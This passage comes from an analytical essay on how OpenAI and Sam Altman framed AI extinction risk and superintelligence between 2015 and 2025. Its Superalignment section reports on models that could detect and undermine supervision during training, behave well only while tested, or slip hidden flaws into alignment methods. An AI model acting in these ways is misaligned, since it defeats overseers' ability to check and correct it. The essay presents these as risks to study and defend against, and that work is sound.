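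In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that OpenAI was founded on the belief that safe and beneficial AI "offers tremendous possibilities for ...". This was a more cheerful account than his spoken answer, in which he said the founders were trying to prevent harm. The two accounts are compatible, but a senator who read only the opening of the written testimony would have got a different impression of why the company existed.

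The hearing is better evidence of how Altman chose to describe the danger to legislators when he was asking them for regulation than of whether he had stopped believing in the worst case. A witness has ordinary reasons to prefer a phrase that nobody can attack, and two weeks later he signed a statement that used the word "extinction".

### A ten-year window and three proposals

Six days after the hearing, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that it was "conceivable" that AI systems would exceed expert skill level in most domains within ten years, and that given "the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive".

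This sits awkwardly with the February essay, since releasing a system and correcting what goes wrong is a reactive method. The two texts fit together if iterative deployment was meant for the systems of 2023 and something stricter for later ones. OpenAI did say that superintelligence would need "special treatment and coordination", and it made three proposals:

1. The leading developers would coordinate. Major governments could set up a single project for many of the existing ones to join, or the developers could agree to limit how much AI capability at the frontier grows each year.
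2. An international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would oversee every project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they released their systems.
3. Researchers would develop the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe. OpenAI called this "an open research question", and in July it announced a programme called Superalignment to work on it.

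The yearly cap was the most specific idea for slowing down, but OpenAI did not suggest a rate or say how anyone would measure capability. In February it had proposed limiting the growth of computing power, which is easier to measure than capability. OpenAI thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make an international authority workable. But a developer who finds a better algorithm can build a more capable system with the same chips, and so could exceed a limit on capability while staying within a limit on computing power.

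A cap of either kind would delay superintelligence without preventing it. Suppose superintelligence needs 1,000 times as much computing power as today's largest model. If developers quadruple their computing power every year, they will get there in about five years, because 4^5 = 1,024. If an agreement limits them to doubling it, they will need about ten, because 2^10 = 1,024. The agreement would lower the chance that superintelligence arrives by any year in between. It would lower the risk of extinction if superintelligence is built only if people used the five extra years to make it safer.

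OpenAI also gave two reasons for building something so dangerous. The first was that superintelligence would lead to a much better world. The second was that stopping its creation would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the benefits were so large, the cost of building it was falling every year, more and more groups were building it, and technology was already heading towards it. OpenAI said that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Altman had given no such reasons in his 2015 email to Musk.

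This is hard to reconcile with the second proposal. An authority that can find every large training run to audit it can presumably also find every one to forbid it. If the surveillance would be too unreliable for a ban, it may be too unreliable for inspections as well. OpenAI could have answered that developers would have less reason to cheat under inspections, which let them carry on, than under a ban. It could also have said that a ban must last forever while the cost of breaking it falls each year. Both answers are reasonable, but neither appears in the text, and the second is also a problem for any regime based on a threshold of computing power.

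Altman soon sounded surer that superintelligence would arrive. At an event in Abu Dhabi, in a remark that Shin had collected by 8 June, he said he did not plan to take OpenAI public soon because "When we develop superintelligence", the company would probably make decisions that investors found very strange. In May such systems had been "conceivable" within ten years. In Abu Dhabi he gave no date but took it for granted that OpenAI would develop superintelligence. This was a passing remark about the stock market, so it should count for less than the signed text.

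### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

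The official list, in Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, gives an OpenAI affiliation for 30 people:

- Senior leaders, founders and a board member: Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati, John Schulman, Wojciech Zaremba, Mark Chen, Srinivas Narayanan and Adam D'Angelo, who sat on the board.
- Leaders and staff in alignment, policy and governance: Jan Leike, Miles Brundage, Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Daniel Kokotajlo.
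- Other staff: Joshua Achiam, Shyamal Anadkat, Irwan Bello, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Rosie Campbell, David Dohan, Adrien Ecoffet, Harrison Edwards, Leo Gao, Scott Gray, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Ryan Lowe, Todor Markov, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Jason Wei.

The center kept accepting signatures, so some staff may have signed after 30 May. Brockman and Pachocki are not on the list, but that does not show that they disagreed with the statement, and Brockman had signed a text about existential risk eight days earlier. Musk is not on the list either, although Shin named him as a signatory. In March, Musk had signed a different letter, which called for a six-month pause in developing more advanced systems.

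Altman had declined to sign the March letter and criticised it for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that the 22-word extinction statement he did sign was hardly more nuanced. The statement needed less nuance because it did not call for a pause. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a ‘risk of extinction’*, noted that it set no specific goals beyond encouraging discussion.

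This made the statement easy to sign for people who disagreed about almost everything else. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who had recently left Google to talk more openly about the risks, had refused to sign the March letter because he thought people in China would continue even if people in America stopped. He signed the new statement in May. He had said that month that superintelligence might be only 20 years away, which was twice the period in OpenAI's text. The center wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and fewer people would have signed a statement with a date in it.

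Signing the statement therefore meant agreeing that AI could cause extinction, and that this was likely enough to justify a worldwide effort to prevent it. The statement gives no probability or date, and its signatories did not promise to slow down or stop building AI.

Two dangers can deserve similar priority even if one is much more likely than the other. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will kill all eight billion people and a 10% chance of a nuclear war that kills 800 million. The expected number of deaths is 80 million in each case, so this person could sign the statement in good conscience while believing that nuclear war is ten times as likely as extinction from AI. But many readers took the statement's comparison with nuclear war as a claim about how likely or how dangerous AI was. The center encouraged this reading by heading its press release "Risk of Extinction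 from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Shin wrote that Altman had signed a statement "saying that A.I. is as dangerous as nuclear war".

### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

Critics quickly objected that warnings about extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as misinformation and bias. Bove reported that some accused chief executives like Altman of trying to distract people on purpose. The journal Nature took the critics' side in an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

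The Center for AI Safety had anticipated the objection, writing in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms people were already feeling. Dan Hendrycks, its director, said there that governments and the industry also needed to confront the threat to human existence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about risk assessment, answers the Nature editorial similarly, asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

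In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether people care about both existential risk and immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

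Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing an outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence that the headlines made people less concerned about immediate harms. In the third experiment, people rated these harms considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

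One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few differences are likely to appear by chance in that many tests. After they corrected for this, the drop was just short of statistical significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, which was not significant.

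These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make ordinary people forget about bias or job losses. They are less informative about the charge against Altman. Reading five headlines is far less exposure than months of news coverage. More importantly, a survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a senator planning a hearing has to divide the time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction. It treats the result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can overlook well-documented harms.

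### Was it self-interest?

In a related criticism, a writer for the website Flux questioned the motives of the people who had built AI, profited from it and were now leading the campaign to warn about it. The writer asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One answer the writer gave was that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat demands far less of these people than dealing with the harm their products already do.

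The criticism is more pointed when it concerns regulation. Licences and audits cost money, and a company with billions from Microsoft can afford them more easily than a new competitor. If legislators believe that AI might kill everyone, they may adopt rules that happen to protect the leading companies, and OpenAI would then gain from the warning whether or not it was true.

In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI said that companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models below a "significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. Altman had also told the senators that oversight should focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023).

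The exemption would protect a university laboratory or a small start-up. It would do less for a company trying to overtake OpenAI, because that company would have to cross the threshold and then pay for the audits. The proposals would also have placed little burden on OpenAI at the time, because it judged the risks of "today's systems" to be similar to those of other internet technologies and thought society's likely approaches to them were appropriate. The text cannot show whether OpenAI treated current and later systems differently out of self-interest or because it sincerely thought the extreme danger lay in later ones.

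Self-interest is a poor explanation for the statement as a whole, because many of its hundreds of signatories were professors with no AI product to protect. Self-interest also can't easily explain where Altman's belief came from, since he asked governments to regulate superintelligence in March 2015, nine months before OpenAI existed. By 2023 he had a company to protect, and that may well have affected which rules he asked for.

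## July 2023 to August 2024: a plan to make superintelligence safe within four years

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team led by Sutskever and Leike, to work on making superintelligence safe, a technical problem the company had called "an open research question" in May. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike wrote that the power of superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and in the next sentence that superintelligence "could arrive this decade". OpenAI had not previously paired a date with extinction so plainly.

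### The date and the deadline

In May, OpenAI had called it "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains by 2033. Six weeks later, it said that superintelligence itself could arrive by the end of the decade. But its wording, "we believe it could", is as consistent with a 10% chance as with a 60% one. Sutskever and Leike explained in a footnote that they were very uncertain how fast the technology would develop, so they had chosen the harder target of aligning superintelligence rather than AGI. That choice would make sense even if they thought superintelligence was unlikely to arrive so soon.

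They also admitted that OpenAI had no way to steer or control such a system, or to prevent it from "going rogue". Someone who believes all this might conclude that OpenAI should stop until it has a solution. Shapira argued for a pause that month in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead*. The article's subheading quoted a member of the new team, who called it the "notkilleveryoneism" team.

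Sutskever and Leike concluded that OpenAI should solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027. If superintelligence arrived at the end of the decade, that would leave at least two and a half years to spare, but an earlier arrival would leave less time or none. They did not promise that OpenAI would delay its other research until their safety research caught up. If the team was not very confident in its solutions, they hoped its findings would let OpenAI and others "plan appropriately", which could mean stopping or only taking more care.

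The announcement was also a job advertisement. In 2015 OpenAI had left extinction out of a text meant to attract researchers, but in 2023 the danger of extinction was the reason for the job. People recruiting for such a team need to present the problem as urgent and solvable, which is a reason to discount their optimism somewhat.

### A machine that does alignment research

OpenAI aligned its chatbots mainly by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes software that no engineer can follow, people can reward it only for software that looks right, which may have flaws they cannot see. Sutskever and Leike therefore expected the method to fail for systems much smarter than people.

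Their goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence in steps. People would have to align only a system about as capable as themselves, whose work they could still hope to check, and it would help them with the next one. They planned to build the first such researcher in three stages:

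1. Training: AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, which researchers call scalable oversight. For example, one model could point out errors in another's program, leaving a person to judge only whether those errors were real. The team would also study generalisation, meaning whether a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they cannot.
2. Validation: Automated searches would look for situations in which the model behaved badly. Other automated tools would examine the model's internal workings for signs of trouble.
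3. Stress testing: The team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught the worst of them.

The third stage tests the other two. A model passing every check means little unless researchers know that the checks catch bad models.

According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team published experiments in December 2023 in which it got a less powerful model to control a more powerful one. The weaker model stood in for a person supervising a smarter machine. This was progress on the first stage, but the analogy is imperfect because a superintelligence might recognise its supervisors' mistakes and exploit them.

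### Can people trust the helper?

If the automated researcher is misaligned, it could propose alignment methods with hidden flaws, and people would then use those methods on a more capable system. The plan therefore seems to require solving alignment before building the researcher that is supposed to solve it.

The plan avoids this circularity if aligning a human-level system is much easier than aligning a superintelligence. That is plausible, since people can often check work they could not have produced. A mathematician, for example, can follow a proof she would never have found. But nobody can test a claim about a future superintelligence's behavior on the system itself before it exists, so a bad argument might look convincing until it is too late. And if thousands of copies of the automated researcher are working at once, people will not have time to read everything they write and will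 have to rely on some copies to check others.

Sutskever and Leike acknowledged part of the problem in another footnote, where they warned that models might in future learn to "detect and undermine supervision during training". A model that detects when people are testing it can behave well during the test and badly afterwards.

Stress testing would provide only limited evidence that the team's methods work. If the team trained 50 misaligned models and caught all 50, its methods could still miss 6% of such models, because methods with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.94^50 ≈ 0.045). The result would also apply only to models like those 50, which the team made misaligned on purpose. A model that became misaligned by accident might be harder to catch.

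Sutskever and Leike called superintelligence alignment "fundamentally a machine learning problem". If they were right, a machine that is good at alignment research will probably also be good at making AI more capable, and could bring superintelligence closer. Whether it makes people safer then depends on how much its owner uses it for each.

### Optimism and evidence

Sutskever and Leike said success was not guaranteed, but they were optimistic that "a focused, concerted effort can solve this problem". They gave three reasons: many ideas had shown promise in preliminary experiments, researchers had better ways to measure progress, and they could study many of the problems in existing models. These are good reasons to do the research, but not evidence that any method will work on a superintelligence.

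The two authors set a much higher standard for having solved the problem, which was to provide "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community". OpenAI could not meet this standard just by declaring itself satisfied, and the team never claimed to have met it.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 50% if superintelligence arrives before anyone has solved alignment, and zero if it arrives afterward. A person who is 80% confident of a solution in time should put the risk from superintelligence arriving at 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. If that confidence falls to 40%, the risk rises to 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. So a person can be fairly calm about superintelligence arriving early because they expect research that nobody has done yet to succeed, but they should become less calm if that research doesn't happen.

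### The removal and return of Altman

Sutskever was preoccupied by the arrival of AGI that summer. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* excerpts an account in The Atlantic based on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees. According to a researcher who was present, Sutskever told new colleagues that "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". He wanted the bunker to protect the scientists from governments that would covet the technology. It would be little use against a superintelligence trying to kill everyone, so the remark is better evidence that he expected AGI soon than that he expected extinction. He also worried about the machines themselves. Mollman (2023) reported that he told Technology Review it was "obviously important" that no superintelligence should go rogue.

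On 17 November the board, which included Sutskever, removed Altman as chief executive. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. It did not accuse him of neglecting safety.

An unnamed source soon gave Bloomberg another explanation for Altman's removal, saying that he and the board had disagreed about safety, commercialisation and the speed of development, according to Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe*. But Emmett Shear, whom the board had just appointed interim chief executive, wrote on 20 November that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" (Shear, 2023).

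OpenAI's staff rebelled, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in removing Altman, and he and several other directors left the board. He later confirmed in court that the remaining directors had discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

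A new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The firm found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to a New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised in 2026, WilmerHale did not produce a written report, so outsiders cannot check OpenAI's summary against one.

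Three of the directors who removed Altman have since linked their distrust of him to safety. Helen Toner said he had often given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they worked (Engadget, *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*). Tasha McCauley testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 that the board had begun to doubt its oversight at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had compiled evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". He said such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI (Reuters).

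Altman testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he attributed some of the dispute to misunderstandings. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. But Musk's case was that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the board.

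The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive without disagreeing with him about any particular product, and that loss may matter to them mainly because the company's work is dangerous. If they cannot believe what he tells them about safety checks, they cannot supervise those checks. Safety was probably part of why candour mattered so much to the board. The evidence that the board removed Altman for moving too fast towards superintelligence is much weaker, and comes mostly from Bloomberg's unnamed source.

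### Two departures, two explanations

Sutskever did not return to work after Altman's reinstatement, though he remained formally employed for another six months. Kahn's sources said he had no access to the Superalignment team's work during that time and no part in directing it. On 14 May 2024 he announced he was leaving. In a post that Fortune (2024) reprinted, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and Murati.

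Leike wrote only "I resigned" on 15 May, then explained why two days later. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reported that he had joined because he thought OpenAI would be the best place in the world for this research, but had disagreed with its leadership about core priorities until they "finally reached a breaking point". He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In other posts, which The Decoder quoted, he called building machines smarter than people "an inherently dangerous endeavor" and said his team had been "sailing against the wind".

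Within a week, Sutskever and Leike, who wrote the July announcement, had given nearly opposite accounts of the company. Leike's deserves more weight, because he made specific complaints and had been running the team in Sutskever's absence. Departing employees also had a financial reason to be polite. Kahn reported that OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of anyone who criticised it. Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing the paperwork.

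Sutskever may have meant what he wrote, but it is hard to reconcile with his later testimony. In a 2025 deposition he gave another reason for leaving, that he "had a big new vision", according to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He later founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, so he had evidently not ruled out building superintelligence.

Hinton, who had supervised Sutskever's doctorate, gave Bloomberg a simpler explanation, that people like Sutskever wanted to spend significant resources on safety while "people interested in profits like Sam Altman didn't". Hinton had not worked at OpenAI, and his explanation leaves out the possibility that Sutskever and Altman disagreed about which safety work was useful.

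### Where did the computing power go?

After Leike resigned, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team and reassigned its remaining members, who numbered about 25. The team had lasted ten months of its planned four years. (Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, placed the closure at the end of 2024 in her testimony, but Kahn reported it in May.)

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. The words "to date" fixed the amount of compute, or computing power, that OpenAI had promised. If it had secured 100 units by July 2023, the promise covered 20 units, even if its total later grew to 1,000 and 20 units was only 2% of it.

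Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the company's later growth cannot explain the shortfall. They said leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, including requests for spare capacity between quarterly budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. Five of the six said the shortage worsened after the November crisis, when the team lost Sutskever's influence, while another source said it had existed from the start.

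One source said nobody had told the team how the 20% would be spread over the four years. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. At 5% a year, the team should have had about 4% after ten months. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the actual figure at around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, though it is not clear whether that is a share of the July 2023 total. If most of the 20% was due in the fourth year, OpenAI might not have been behind schedule when it closed the team.

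OpenAI had pledged the computing power to the problem, not to the team alone, and had said that it expected many teams to contribute. In its defence, it could therefore also have tried to count alignment work done elsewhere in the company towards the pledge. It did not make this argument to Kahn, whose requests for comment it did not answer.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their shares or both, but there were six of them, and Leike had said under his own name that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute". This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI gave the team far less compute than most readers of the announcement would have expected. The evidence that OpenAI broke its promise is weaker, but only because the promise was so vague. OpenAI never ran the effort on the scale it had described, so none of this shows that the problem was too hard for the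 team to solve.

### What OpenAI did instead

In their joint reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman did not say whether OpenAI had delivered the computing power. They wrote that the company's safety work had to keep improving as the stakes rose with each model, and called for rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theoretical work to make later ones safe. This approach resembles the iterative deployment OpenAI had proposed in February 2023. But testing the next model does not solve the problem OpenAI had warned of in its July announcement, that people would not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves.

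On 27 May OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, led by Altman, to advise on critical safety decisions across the company. The committee could recommend delaying a dangerous model, but unlike the old team, it was not meant to develop methods for controlling one. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) nevertheless described the two as having the same charge.

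Fortune (2024) listed eight more researchers who had left by August: the co-founder John Schulman, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo had quit in April, telling Vox that he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to "responsibly handle AGI". At least eight of the 30 people who had signed the extinction statement with an OpenAI affiliation had now left, including Sutskever and Leike. Those who left did not all give the same reasons, and a list of departures does not show how much safety research continued.

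The idea of an automated researcher outlasted the team. The one Altman and Pachocki forecast in 2026 for March 2028 is broader, since OpenAI's research includes making models more capable as well as aligning them.

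## September 2024 to December 2025: superintelligence in "a few thousand days"

On 23 September 2024, four months after OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, Altman published *The Intelligence Age* on his personal blog. The essay was about how much good AI would do, but its one sentence on when superintelligence might arrive made headlines (Altman, 2024). That forecast was hardly earlier than those OpenAI had made in 2023. The bigger change was that Altman no longer mentioned extinction, either in this essay or in those that followed in 2025.

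### A hedged date and a firm promise

Altman wrote that it was "possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He added that it might take longer, "but I'm confident we'll get there".

Altman was sure that superintelligence would arrive, but not when. He called it "possible" within "a few thousand days" without giving odds, and he set no deadline, since he added that "it may take longer". If superintelligence has not arrived by 2040, he will still be able to point out that he said it might take longer.

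"A few thousand" is also a loose number. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’*, converted 2,000 days to five and a half years and 5,000 to just under fourteen. ouchaku (2024), in *Sam Atlman の予測(2024-09-23)*, a Japanese blog post that reprints the essay, used the 5,000-day reading. Counting from the day Altman published the essay:

- 2,000 days end in March 2030.
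- 3,000 days end in December 2032.
- 5,000 days end in June 2038.

By 5 December 2026, 803 days had passed, or 40% of the shortest of these periods and 16% of the longest, so it was too early to say that the forecast had failed.

OpenAI's leaders had given similar dates before. In May 2023 they gave a ten-year window for AI to surpass experts in most domains. That window ends about 3,160 days after Altman's essay, in the middle of his range. In July 2023 Sutskever and Leike said that superintelligence could arrive "this decade", which ends about 2,000 days after the essay. In 2015 Altman already thought that superintelligence was very likely to arrive eventually.

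Altman's reasoning had changed since 2015, when he wrote that researchers might be completely off track or "one algorithm away". In 2024 he wrote that humanity had found the algorithm, deep learning, in which a program with many layers of artificial neurons picks up patterns from data. He said it could learn "any distribution of data", by which he meant the underlying rules that produce the data, and that it "got predictably better with scale". He thought most of the remaining work was building more chips and power stations, and wrote that "we will solve the remaining problems".

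Even if developers know how much better the next model will be, they can't predict when superintelligence will arrive without knowing how good a model has to be to count as superintelligent. In *Three Observations*, an essay from early 2025, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If the logarithm is to base ten, each one-point increase in intelligence requires ten times the resources. Altman did not say what one point amounts to or how many points lead to superintelligence, so nobody can calculate a date from the formula.

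The formula shows that the forecast of "a few thousand days" depends on investors as well as on technology. If each step costs ten times as much as the last, progress continues only while investors keep multiplying what they spend. Altman expected them to do so because he thought the economic value of each step rose even faster than its cost.

### Wars over too little AI

Altman wrote that the arrival of the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story" and called its challenges "very complex and extremely high-stakes", but he described only two harms in any detail.

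One was disruption to work. He expected a significant change in labour markets, "good and bad", but thought most jobs would change more slowly than people expected. He had "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" and said that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

The other was scarcity. If people did not build enough infrastructure, he wrote, AI would become a very limited resource "that wars get fought over" and mostly a tool for the rich. In 2015 he had warned that the machine itself might kill everyone in pursuit of some unrelated goal. The deaths he mentioned in 2024 would come from wars over too little AI, and his remedy was to build more of it. Both dangers could be real, but someone worried about the first might want to slow construction down, while someone worried about the second would want to speed it up.

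Altman did mention "the risks in front of us", and he may have meant to include extinction, but a reader new to the subject would have had no reason to think so. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) complained that he "doesn't even bother to counter the fears" about AI. He also assured readers that the remaining problems would be solved, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's admission fourteen months earlier that it had no way to steer or control a superintelligence. He did not say what had made him more confident since then.

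### "Confident we know how to build AGI"

Altman's next essay, *Reflections*, marked ChatGPT's second birthday. VentureBeat (2025) dated it to 5 January 2025. Altman gave no date for AGI or superintelligence, but wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to aim for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word".

The phrase "as we have traditionally understood it" leaves unclear which of OpenAI's definitions he meant, and journalists used different ones. VentureBeat defined AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", while TIME used the older definition based on economically valuable work.

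Some of OpenAI's admirers mistook knowing how to build AGI for having built it, or read too much into teasers that its employees were posting online, and rumours spread that the company had already achieved AGI. Fortune (2025) reported on 20 January that Altman had told them to lower their expectations "100x". If he had only wanted excitement, he could have let the rumours spread.

*Reflections* contains more about safety than the 2024 essay. Altman repeated that the best way to make an AI system safe was to release it "iteratively and gradually", and said that OpenAI believed in leading the world in safety and alignment research. He wrote of the need to act with great care, but did not mention the catastrophe that this care was supposed to prevent. He wrote that with superintelligence "we can do anything else", and gave scientific discovery, abundance and prosperity as examples.

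He also called his removal in November 2023 "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He attributed the loss of colleagues to fast growth, saying that start-ups usually see a lot of turnover at each new level of scale and that people's interests "naturally diverge". That may be true of many who left, but it doesn't explain the departure of Leike, who had said publicly that he was leaving because the company put products ahead of safety.

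### "The takeoff has started"

Altman (2025) went furthest in *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June. He opened with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and wrote that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. Taken literally, the phrase means that it was too late to turn back, but Altman offered no argument for that and probably meant only that the process was well under way.

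His evidence for a takeoff was that AI had begun to help people build better AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which an AI improves itself and each improved version does the same. He said this was different from a system rewriting its own code unaided. He expected other processes to reinforce themselves too. For example, if people made the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, those robots might dig the ore, drive the trucks and run the factories to make more.

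He was using "takeoff" more loosely than in January 2023, when he meant progress beyond roughly human abilities. In June 2025, he said existing systems were smarter than people in many ways, but not in all. The essay's dated forecasts are more modest than its opening. He thought 2026 would "likely" bring systems that could "figure out novel insights" and that 2027 "may" bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. He gave no date for superintelligence, saying only that it was "close".

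Altman did make part of his plan depend on safety, which he had not done in the two earlier essays. He suggested that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem first, so that people could "robustly guarantee" that AI systems pursue what humanity really wants over the long term. The next step would be to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

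A robust guarantee would rule out, say, a 5% chance of disaster that a government might accept under pressure. But the second step covers only the distribution of superintelligence, so the plan leaves open whether anyone should build it before the first step is complete. Altman did not say what OpenAI would do if it had a superintelligence in its data centre and no guarantee.

Altman illustrated misalignment with social media feeds, whose algorithms are very good at keeping people scrolling but override what they want from their lives. The example explains misalignment well, because the feed maximises what its designers measure and not what its users would choose on reflection, much like a cleaning robot that covers its own camera. But the harm in the example is wasted time and, perhaps, something worse for some teenagers. A reader would not learn from it that the same fault in a far more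 capable system might kill everyone, as Altman had argued ten years earlier.

Readers who shared Altman's hopes and readers who didn't both noticed that he was trying to reassure them. The growth enthusiast fasterplease, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, took the essay seriously but called him "hardly a disinterested observer" and pointed out that its title makes superintelligence sound manageable. The critic thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thanked Altman for publishing his thoughts but objected that he was trying to persuade people that everything would be fine, when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman had used similar words in 2015, when he wrote that the good outcome was "not the default case".

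### Ten years apart

The table compares the three main essays with the first of Altman's two posts from 2015. The last three rows show how often he used each word.

| | *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015) | *The Intelligence Age* (2024) | *Reflections* (January 2025) | *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does he expect superintelligence? | Perhaps ten years, perhaps a hundred; "probably still somewhat far away" | Possibly in "a few thousand days", possibly later | No date | "Close"; no date |
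| What worst case does he admit? | A machine kills everyone | Wars over scarce AI | None described | Some things "go really wrong"; whole classes of jobs disappear |
| How confident is he? | Arrival very likely at some point; survival "may not be possible" | "Confident" of arrival; remaining problems will be solved | "Confident" that OpenAI knows how to build AGI | The "least-likely part of the work" is done |
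| Does he give a probability of extinction? | No | No | No | No |
| "Extinction" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Existential" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Alignment" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2, plus 1 "misalignment" |

The 2015 post is by far the most alarming of the four. In it, Altman wrote that a machine might "kill us all", that it "wipes us out" while doing something else, and that it could "destroy every human in the universe". None of the later essays contains a phrase like these. Because he made his point in ordinary words, anyone relying on the word counts would wrongly conclude that he worried slightly more each time he wrote.

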